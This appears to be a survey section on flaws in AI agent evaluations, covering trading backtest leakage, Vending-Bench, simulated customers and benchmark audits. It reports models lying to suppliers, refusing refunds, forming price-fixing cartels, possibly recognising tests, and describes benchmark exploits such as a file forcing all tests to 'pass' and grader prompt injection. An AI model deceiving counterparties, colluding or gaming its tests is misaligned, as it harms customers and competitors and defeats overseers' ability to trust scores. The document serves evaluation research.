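Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, used the same testbed, TradeArena, to measure how execution affects one strategy's return. The strategy follows fixed rules based on price momentum and news, with limits on risk. In simulated markets, it returned 48.6% with ideal execution and 42.3% with realistic execution, which included delays, partial fills and rejected orders.

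On real prices the gap was far larger. Trading the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ethereum once a week from May 2021 to May 2026, the strategy returned 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with realistic execution. Buying and holding the same assets returned 14.3% under the realistic rules, so the strategy's apparent advantage in returns depended entirely on ideal execution. Its worst fall was still smaller, at 37% compared with 63% for buy-and-hold.

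The realistic setting may have been too harsh. It rejected 62 of the strategy's orders and 68 of the buy-and-hold portfolio's, although the assets are among the most heavily traded in the world and the strategy made decisions only weekly. If an ordinary account would have had fewer rejections, the true dependence is smaller than 82.9 points. Worse execution also doesn't always lower returns. In a one-week test on 51 stocks, adding a delay turned a loss of 1.4% into a gain of 2.0%, presumably by luck.

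Published studies often give too little detail for a reader to make this kind of correction. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, 14 of which made claims that trading costs could affect. None of the 14 met the review's standard, which required a study to state its commission and at least one other cost of trading or holding assets for all its relevant experiments. Seven reported something about costs, and the other seven reported nothing about them.

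Xu and colleagues also cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several language-model agents play roles such as analyst and trader. On five stocks over one year, the reproduction's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. They add that the published results are not detailed enough to reconstruct the ratio or check all the costs, so the halving is more an illustration than a firm estimate.

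The 18 studies were hand-picked, and an unreported cost doesn't prove that a return was inflated. Still, Yao and Zheng (2026) came to a similar view in *Beyond Agent Architecture* from 30 studies, which generally explained the design of their agents more clearly than the timing and cost of their trades. Language-model agents also cost money to run, which Xu and colleagues count as a trading expense. A $500 bill would take 5% of a $10,000 account and 0.005% of a $10 million one.

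### Trading on tomorrow's information

Look-ahead means making a simulated trade with information that nobody could have had at the time. Adding fees to the simulation does not make such a trade realistic. Look-ahead resembles the use of later commits in software benchmarks.

A common error is to calculate a signal from a day's closing price and then trade at that same close. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this and four other timing or data errors inflate backtest results. Their correct version uses information up to one day's close and buys at the next day's open. They changed one rule at a time and kept everything else fixed, including the stocks, model and costs. They tested six kinds of forecasting model on large US and Chinese companies from 2016 to 2024.

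Trading at the same close changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.31 and +0.48, and in most settings the effect was small. Trading at the day's open on a signal that already included that day's high, low, close and volume had a much larger effect, raising the Sharpe ratio from 0.68 to about 22 for a simple linear model on US stocks with a five-day forecast. Using an average centred on the current day, which included prices from later days, had nearly as large an effect. Scores that high are easy to notice, but a rise from 0.93 to 1.41, the largest that same-close trading produced, would look like a better model.

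A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date can let a simulated trader act on news before it is published. A report published at 16:05 counts as known at the 16:00 close, so the trader profits from the jump that the report causes. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and bets against it after bad news. On data from 2026, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade with headlines matched by date. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when the headlines arrived at their actual publication times and the rule traded at the next open. The 178 headlines published after the close account for most of the difference.

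The choice of stocks can also build hindsight into a test. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are among the largest today. Held in equal amounts through 2020, they returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Part of that gap is survivorship bias, because nobody in January 2020 could have picked companies by their size in 2026. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model strategies on more than 100 stocks over two decades and found that the advantages reported in earlier studies deteriorated.

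A language model can introduce information about the future even when it is given no data, because its training data may describe what happened next. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how particular stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

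Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a study, *Profit Mirage*, in which the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on a period after their training data ended. Xu and colleagues point out that a later test period also has different market conditions, so a drop in returns cannot prove that the agents had relied on memory, though that is the obvious explanation. Hiding company names doesn't fully rule out memory either, because other details may still identify the period.

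### A benchmark without look-ahead

Wang built a benchmark, rta-bench-1, to close these routes. It replays the US stock market's rise in 2026, its fall in 2022, and its crash and rebound in 2020. After every fifth market close, the agent receives prices, its portfolio and only headlines published before that close. Its orders trade at the next open, and the agent pays 5 basis points plus a tenth of the overnight price change plus an allowance for market impact. No order can exceed 1% of a stock's average daily volume.

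Each period comes in two versions, one with real names and dates and one with codes in their place. Wang also tests the replay for leaks. A program replaces everything after a chosen day with random data and feeds in the agent's recorded replies again. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future was reaching it. The chosen day has to be one on which the agent makes a decision. When Wang planted leaks, the check caught all 48 using decision days, but using days at fixed intervals it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

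Six models from four companies made 91 runs. Wang split each run's return into the part that came from holding the market or certain styles of stock, such as growth companies, and the remainder, called alpha, which could reflect skill in choosing stocks. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and they averaged −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same industry. The agents' real choices ranked on average at the 54th percentile of the random ones, compared with the 50th expected from choosing without skill.

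A single run could have missed real skill, because its alpha had to reach roughly 14% a year to count as significant. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence, but it covers general-purpose agents that read public news about very large companies, and most of the models were small or mid-sized.

Wang then restored the look-ahead in 18 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents received each evening's headlines before the close, but their orders still traded at the next open. Returns were 1.4 points lower than in the matching runs without the leak, a difference within the noise. Even when Wang credited each decision with the price change since the close, the decisions that the leak could have affected showed no significant gain. The same leak had turned a losing headline rule into a profitable one, so how much it inflates a score depends on the policy, as with sliding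 in Habitat.

Memorization had little effect too. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with real names than with codes, although it had clearly memorized information about 2022. Real names mainly led the agents to hold more stock. But a different prompt might lead a model to use what it has memorized, so this result doesn't show that old test periods are safe.

### Replayed order books and live trials

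An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting at each price. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded order books from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. An agent can accept a waiting offer immediately, or add its own offer behind those already in the queue and pay a lower fee if that offer is accepted. The benchmark therefore uses the offers recorded at that moment instead of assuming that every order trades at the closing price.

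In four events from January 2026, an agent built on GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.8% of its money, while an agent that traded at random lost 0.13%. The model's prompt included a warning that fees were high and an instruction to trade only with a clear advantage, but the agent traded 2,077 contracts, compared with 83 for the random agent. Fees are at most 1.75 cents per contract, so they account for at most about $36 of its $111 loss. Most of the loss came from bad bets, and the agent would still have lost money in an evaluation that left out fees.

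Replay can also show how costs affect later trades. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), another test on prediction markets, runs the same strategy over the same period with different fees, delays, order sizes and starting capital. In these runs, a higher fee leaves less money for the next order.

When an agent trades against a recording of a market, the other traders can't respond to its orders. In a live market, if the agent bought every contract on offer at 40 cents, they might raise their prices or withdraw. Arora and Malpani say their simulator leaves out these reactions, latency, and some of the exchange's rules about whose order trades first. The error is probably small for an agent that buys ten contracts and serious for one that buys every contract on offer.

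Live trials remove look-ahead because future prices don't exist yet, but the trades may still be simulated. LiveTradeBench, for example, gives agents market data as it arrives and simulates their trades without fees or spreads, as Xu and colleagues note.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of both kinds. In the first, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and a language model traded it among 12 highly speculative tokens for 21 days. Every exchange of one token for another cost 2.3%. The median account ended with 49.2% of its starting money, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

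With a 2.3% fee on each trade, exchanging a whole account 30 times would halve it even if prices never moved. The accounts averaged about 86 transactions each, though many presumably involved only part of the money. The fee could therefore explain much of the loss, but so could the tokens, the weakest of which the organisers periodically eliminated. Separating the two effects would require repeating the same three weeks with a lower fee, which is impossible in a live market.

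The second trial used live prices but mostly imaginary money. Its agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and let traders bet more than the cash in their accounts. The simulation omitted slippage and the regular "funding" payments that holders of these contracts make to one another. It also closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. Between June 8 and July 26, 2026, the agents lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would still have lost $148,000 with no fee.

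These agents were not profitable even with free trading, so adding realistic costs would be very unlikely to change that result. A profit under the same rules would have been much harder to interpret, because the missing costs might have cancelled it. The trial's few real-money positions were worth between $14 and $2,000, too small to show how far a large fund's orders would move the price.

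## Simulated customers and unenforced laws

A trading simulator can take its prices from market records, but a simulated shop or service desk also needs people who complain, haggle and make mistakes. Language models usually play these people. In τ-bench, one model follows a short written brief to play a customer who wants to change a flight, while the agent replies and calls the airline's tools. The grader then compares the airline's database with the correct final state. A simulated business runs longer and has more characters, and its score is usually the money left at the end.

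Such a test can reward infeasible conduct in two ways. The simulated people may yield too easily, as when a supplier believes a claim that a real one would check. Or an illegal act may have no consequences, because no cheated customer claims a refund or shops elsewhere and no regulator imposes a fine. (Simulated tools that skip their own checks are a separate fault, in the software.)

### A simulated year with a vending machine

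*Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced the first version of Andon Labs' test to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly over a long period. Each part of the job was simple, but the agents' performance often got worse as the simulation went on.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, change terms or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

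According to its instructions, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after one year. The published score is the average balance over five or six runs. Refusing refunds and lying to suppliers don't lower the score directly. They could lower it indirectly if customers stayed away, but Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as influences on sales and doesn't mention the machine's reputation.

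In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

### What the models did for money

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three new models with earlier ones. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made up the number.

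| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
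| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices that matched reality |

One of Opus 5.5's lies increased its profit by lowering the price it paid for soda. It was paying $1.35 per can, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price, which saved 35 cents a can.

A real wholesaler might also have believed the email, or might have asked to see an invoice. Nobody has measured how often Vending-Bench's suppliers make concessions compared with real ones, but some of their concessions look generous. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also been buying from competitors.

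The refunds involved less money. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. In its review of the year, the model estimated that refusing refunds had saved it "hundreds of dollars". Savings of $400 would be 5% of its final balance of $8,017.

These sums don't show how much any model's score depended on misconduct. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did so without lying, so a high score doesn't require lying, but a less capable model might still have earned much less by being honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. Honesty could have lowered its earnings, but Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, another of the company's tests, so it may simply have been a weaker agent.

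### Cartels in the arena

Price-fixing needs competitors, so it can happen only in the arena. Opus 5's $11,182 is the average from runs the model played alone, so none of it came from price-fixing, although TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both present it as the result of a competition.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes one of the agreements that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 made in an arena contest. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's sales of water fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

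The management replied to every report that it might or might not act, and it never intervened. In a real city, an email proposing a minimum price could become evidence in a criminal case. In the simulation, the only deterrent was that the other agents might cheat. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

Cartels can also last long enough to raise prices. In an earlier contest, Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 planned to make a rival depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

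The trend isn't simply towards more collusion. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it each time. In its four arena games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, none of the three models colluded, and Sol still finished well ahead, averaging $10,530.

Developers' own tests can give a different impression of the same model. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's release material for Opus 5 reported the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, five days before Andon Labs published its findings. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's figure covers its own test situations, while Vending-Bench puts a model under pressure to make money over a simulated year.

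A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Claude Fable 5.2, says the model remembered the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were staged. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Its suspicion may have caused the timid trading, but the report doesn't establish this. An evaluator also can't assume that a model that cheats in a simulation it recognises would be honest in a real shop. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that models distinguish simulations from reality as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life.

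### Shops with real customers

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains that the model could research suppliers, answer requests, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase made no profit because the model's mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. The second phase went better, but the organisers had changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the division of roles all at once, so nobody can say which change helped.

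Real customers have exploited the agent much as agents exploit simulated suppliers. Wall Street Journal reporters talked a vending agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish ruined a real vending business that started with $1,000.

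By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines, which six models had run for more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' total sales at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, and notes that this is not profit.

The company then moved on to whole shops. Its agent Luna received $100,000, signed a lease and opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026, according to *World's first AI store manager* and local press reports. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Fortune, 2026). *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the agent decided to dismiss an employee in August. A real dismissal can lead to a legal claim against Andon Labs, so the company has a reason to supervise its agent that no simulated management has. When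 a journalist from SFGate visited in September, the shop had no customers and was losing money.

A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café's opening weeks enthusiastically. Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $5,000) and a loss on one event. The sales figure alone isn't enough to determine whether the café covers its rent and wages.

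The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has the poorest results so far. Models invent businesses and look for paying customers online. The 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales in total, and ten had made none. All 15 were losing money, from $18 to $503 each and $2,742 combined.

These losses and the $15,515 that GPT-6 Astra earned in simulation are not a controlled comparison. The real businesses used various models, mostly older ones in the early cases, and sold different things with different amounts of capital. Some paid rent and wages, and people helped with physical work such as restocking. Some customers were AI researchers or journalists who enjoyed tricking the agent, and publicity may have attracted other customers. The online businesses were new and had to find their own customers, while Vending-Bench supplies passers-by from the first day.

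Each real shop is also only a single run. A controlled test would have the same model run a real shop and a simulated copy with the same stock, costs and location, much as the Habitat researchers scanned their laboratory to simulate it. Without such a test, the real shops show that running a business is harder than the simulated balances suggest, but not how much of the difference comes from lenient suppliers or missing law enforcement.

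### Simulated customers compared with real people

Customer-service tests allow a much cleaner comparison, because researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and leave the agent, the tasks and the grader unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using 451 people and all 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. The participants played the customers described in the tasks, and an agent built on GPT-5.2 tried to help them. The same agent then served 31 language models playing the same customers.

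The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most of the general-purpose models simulating the customer, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, so at most about 14 points of its score depended on the customer being simulated. The agent had the same tools and could ask the same questions in both conditions, so the difference came from the answers it received.

Those answers differed from people's in ways that would make the agent's job easier. A simulated customer often supplied a full name, email address, order number and date at once, while a real one might open by asking for help with a return and give only a first name. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained that a fee was ridiculous and asked the agent to waive it, while simulated customers tended to change the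 subject politely.

Four models trained by their developers specifically to imitate users had the opposite effect and pushed the agent's success rate below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism. One of the models sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that a simulated customer is more lifelike. Instructing a model to behave more like the people in the study didn't work either. In a trial on 50 tasks, some of the model's habits became more like those of real customers, but the agent's success rates moved further from the human figure.

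The grader adds uncertainty to all these figures. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. The 14-point difference is therefore in how often the database matched the expected one, which isn't the same as how often customers were satisfied.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar experiment on 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. They recruited people from three age bands and two dialect groups in the United States, and young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four tasks. The researchers had first run the agent five times on each task with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks at each level from zero successes to five, so the agent's average success rate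 in simulation was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%.

Errors in both directions partly cancel out in the average. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of this pattern is probably chance, since five runs give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty, and a task that scored zero out of five can't score lower on a second try.

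The success rate also varied between groups of people. It was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated average overstated the second group's rate by more than ten points. Scores also depended on which model played the customers. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customers and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

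Real customers caused a larger share of the failures than simulated ones did. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone in 62% of the first group and 40% of the second. A deployed agent has to cope with customers who misread their own order or answer half a question, and a test with well-behaved customers barely rewards this ability.

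Both studies used role-players, who had no money at stake and no real parcel to return, so actual customers might be more careful or much angrier.

A more basic problem is that some simulated customers don't follow their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the customer separately from the agent, checking whether the customer leaks information, invents facts about its situation or ends the conversation early. Evaluators can find these faults without recruiting anyone. But a simulated customer could score well on this benchmark by following its instructions perfectly and still be far more patient than a person.

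### Scoring an illegal profit

A deployed shop agent can email a competitor, agree on an illegal price and collect the extra money. The evaluation is flawed because it counts that money as competence at running a shop.

The violation is still worth recording, because the agent may repeat it in deployment. An evaluator who deleted every illegal transaction would lose this information. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the researchers argue that pressure to recover losses can lead an agent to choose different tools, including illicit ones. They also tested how readily agents with a browser complete illicit purchases at a simulated checkout.

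A grader can account for illegal profit by disqualifying the run, deducting an expected penalty, or reporting profit and violations separately. To compare these, suppose one agent earns 10,200 honestly. A second agent earns 9,800 honestly and 1,000 from a violation that carries a 10% chance of a 5,000 fine. The second agent wins on profit alone, with 10,800.

The expected penalty is the chance of the fine times its size:

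0.10 × 5,000 = 500

The violation therefore still has an expected gain of 1,000 − 500 = 500. After the deduction, the second agent has 10,300 and still wins. The violation would stop paying only if the chance of a fine rose above 20% or the fine rose above 10,000.

The deduction accurately forecasts the owner's finances if the 10% is right. But a company that forbids price-fixing does not intend an exception for cases where the expected fine is small enough. An agent trained on the adjusted score would learn to fix prices at every opportunity. With 20 independent opportunities, it would have an 88% chance of receiving at least one fine, but its expected gain would still be 10,000. It would also profit from hiding the evidence, since halving the chance of a fine to 5% would raise the expected gain per violation from 500 to 750. The calculation also omits the losses of customers who paid too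 much, because those losses never appear in the agent's account.

An evaluator could instead simulate a regulator that imposes the fine at random, which lets the agent respond to being caught. With only a few runs, though, the results would depend mostly on luck. If the agent committed one such violation in each of six runs, there would be a 53% chance that it was never fined. Deducting 500 for each violation avoids this randomness.

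Disqualifying a run for a violation treats the rule as a prohibition, because no profit can compensate for breaking it. The evaluator then needs to define clearly which actions disqualify a run, as Andon Labs does with its rule for separating lies from errors of memory. Price-fixing is an obvious one to include, but a bluff about a competing quote, though dishonest, might be unlawful only in some places. The evaluator must also count a disqualified run as a failure, because if it discards the run, an agent that cheats in five runs out of six could still rank first.

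Separate reporting keeps the most information. The second agent's entry would read 10,800, of which 1,000 came from one violation, and a buyer could reject the agent for that. Andon Labs does something like this when it describes misconduct in its posts, but its leaderboard ranks models by balance alone, and many readers will see only the leaderboard. Dividing the balance into honest and dishonest parts is also harder than this example suggests. Once a supplier has lowered its price because of an invented quote, every later sale of that product earns a little extra, which the agent can spend on more stock.

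## Audits that look for infeasible strategies in code and logs

Auditors have to find an infeasible action before an evaluator can work out how much of a score depends on it. They can read the benchmark's code before any agent runs, attack the benchmark themselves, read the logs of finished runs, or set tasks that an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The simplest way to start is to check the code against a list of known faults.

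### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled such a list from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, published reports of faults, and their own experience of building benchmarks. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity (whether success requires the relevant ability), outcome validity (whether a pass means a finished task), and how openly the developers report weaknesses. The auditor goes through the code and documentation and gives one point for each item the benchmark satisfies.

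The items on infeasible actions are in the part on task validity. Item T.4 requires developers to clear leftover data before each task. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could copy them by reading outside its own area. In ordinary use, the answer isn't in memory until a program has worked it out. Item T.5 requires agents to be completely isolated from the correct answers, which would rule out access to later commits in a coding task and walkthroughs on the web. Item T.10 covers other weaknesses that let an agent pass without doing the task. To find them, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking trial runs for odd results. For example, agents that succeed only on the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

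The items on outcome validity concern grading errors. KernelBench failed here too, because its tests varied the numbers they fed to a program but never the shape or memory layout of the data. As a result, they overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by copying the entire database into its reply, because the grader only searched the reply for the right text.

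The two parts don't perfectly separate infeasible actions from other faults. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, kept its hidden tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite its files without the password and score 100%. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure of isolation (T.5), although replacing the tests is tampering. Some task-validity faults make a benchmark too hard instead of too easy. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

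Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. They also compared results on another benchmark, CVE-Bench, before and after repairs to measure how much its faults had changed the scores.

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one type of attack, the agent must make the application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted it. Agents passed this check so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. The agents were on the same internal network as the server, so they could contact it themselves, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. Blocking this access lowered the agents' success rates by 10%. A separate grading error overstated performance by 32.5%, because the grader gave credit for any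 database query that contained the command SLEEP, even if the database never ran it.

The checklist covers leaked answers much better than other infeasible actions. None of its task-validity items requires the agent's permissions, costs or physical movements to match those it would have in deployment. For example, a trading test that fills every order at the closing price could satisfy all of these items.

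### Attacking the benchmark on purpose

A checklist also depends on the patience of the person using it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the work with BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to break a benchmark. It looks for eight kinds of flaw, which the researchers drew from past incidents:

- isolation failure, where the agent and the grader share a computer or even a process;
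- answers shipped with the test, in its files or at a public web address;
- remote code execution, where the grader runs text from the agent as code;
- prompt injection, where the agent's answer contains instructions to a language model that grades it;
- weak string matching, where an answer passes because it contains the right word somewhere;
- gaps in the evaluation logic, such as a crash that doesn't count as a failure;
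- trust in untrusted output, where the grader accepts a result that the agent could have written;
- excessive permissions, such as administrator rights or internet access that the task doesn't need.

Of these, only shipped answers and excessive permissions mainly concern infeasible actions. The others are mostly weaknesses in grading, which an agent could exploit using only actions that are also available in deployment.

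BenchJack works in three stages. It first maps how the benchmark runs, where the grader reads material from the agent, and which tasks exist. It then searches for the eight flaws and records the location and severity of each one. Finally, it writes an exploit and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible without solving any. The exploit has to run the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

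Wang and colleagues used it on ten popular benchmarks, where it found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test result to "passed". On many WebArena tasks, a single answer listing the numbers from 0 to 999 along with "yes", "no" and a few other words is enough to pass. In NetArena, a test of network management, all 5,000 questions in one section were published with their answers, so an agent could look up each answer. Of these three exploits, only the last is an infeasible action, because a company's network engineer has no file of answers to future faults.

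A perfect score from a program built to cheat shows that a benchmark can be exploited, but not that ordinary agents exploit it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits in the logs of ordinary evaluation runs. BenchJack could break nearly every task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In version 2.1, however, Luo and colleagues confirmed exploits on 10 of the 78 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed and on none of the 68 that GPT-6 Astra had passed. A laboratory that tested only Astra could therefore have got a sound score from a badly insecure benchmark.

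A second coding agent used BenchJack's exploits to patch each benchmark, and BenchJack then attacked it again. Almost all the old exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. The problem in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench was their basic design, which a patch couldn't change.

Wang and colleagues continued with four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could find no further exploits in those two, but a stronger attacker might. The measure also doesn't show whether an honest agent can still pass, since a patch that made every task impossible would also reduce the share to zero. Luo and colleagues describe another system, the hacker-fixer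 loop, in which a third agent checks that legitimate solutions still work.

Replaying the old exploit isn't enough to test a repair. On one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the command that an agent had used to read a later commit, and the replay failed as intended. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the files, and one of seven new agent runs found it. They removed the copy and ran four more attempts with each of two models. None reached the hidden material, and one passed without cheating.

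### Reading the logs of finished runs

A log can show whether an agent used a shortcut. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists the checklist items that logs can help check, including isolation from the correct answers (T.5) and exploitable weaknesses (T.10).

Evaluators have too many logs to read by hand, so they use language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical system. Each reviewer model receives the log, the score, the intended solution and a list of known tricks with examples. It returns the tricks it found, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections whose confidence averaged at least 5 across several reviewers, and people checked every case of successful cheating. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing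 evaluation cheating*, it helps to start with reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases a reviewer misses.

HackDetect, the method from Shao and colleagues, is stricter about evidence. It counts a score as misleading only if the records show that

1. the benchmark exposed a shortcut;
2. the agent used it;
3. the grader gave credit for the result.

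The audit starts from the benchmark's description, the log, the submitted work and the score. A program first picks out suspicious passages, such as a read from a private folder. A language model then examines each passage and may open the saved files, but it can't run anything or change the score. The model has to cite the exact place in the records for each of the three links. A final check rejects citations that don't exist.

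For example, one task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and optimisation problems, was to design a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The task description identified a published design with 60 comparisons as the best known. The agent submitted that design, and its log contained no search for a design. The grader gave the submission full marks. All three links were present, so HackDetect marked the score as misleading.

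HackDetect doesn't count a run if the agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use it, or copies leaked answers but receives no credit for them. But if a fault is entirely within the grader, such as giving full marks to an empty submission, HackDetect classifies the score as misleading even if the agent did nothing to exploit the fault.

Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 53 runs from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, after people had labelled them by hand. In 38 of the runs, the agent had copied from the paper that the problem came from. HackDetect caught 29 of these and also flagged 2 of the 12 runs with genuine solutions. (In the other three, the agent had answered from memory without tools, and HackDetect flagged none of them.) That gives

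precision = 29/(29 + 2) = 0.94

recall = 29/38 = 0.76.

Precision is the share of flagged runs that really involved the shortcut, and recall is the share of shortcut runs that HackDetect flagged.

HackDetect's precision depends on how common the shortcut is, so an auditor can't assume that the 0.94 from Frontier Science also applies to a benchmark where cheating is rare. If only 50 of 1,000 runs used a shortcut, then at the Frontier Science error rates HackDetect would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag about 158 of the other 950, for a precision of 0.19. Its false-alarm rate must be much lower on some other benchmarks, since it flagged none of 300 runs on an internal coding test and matched all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench, a test of machine-learning research.

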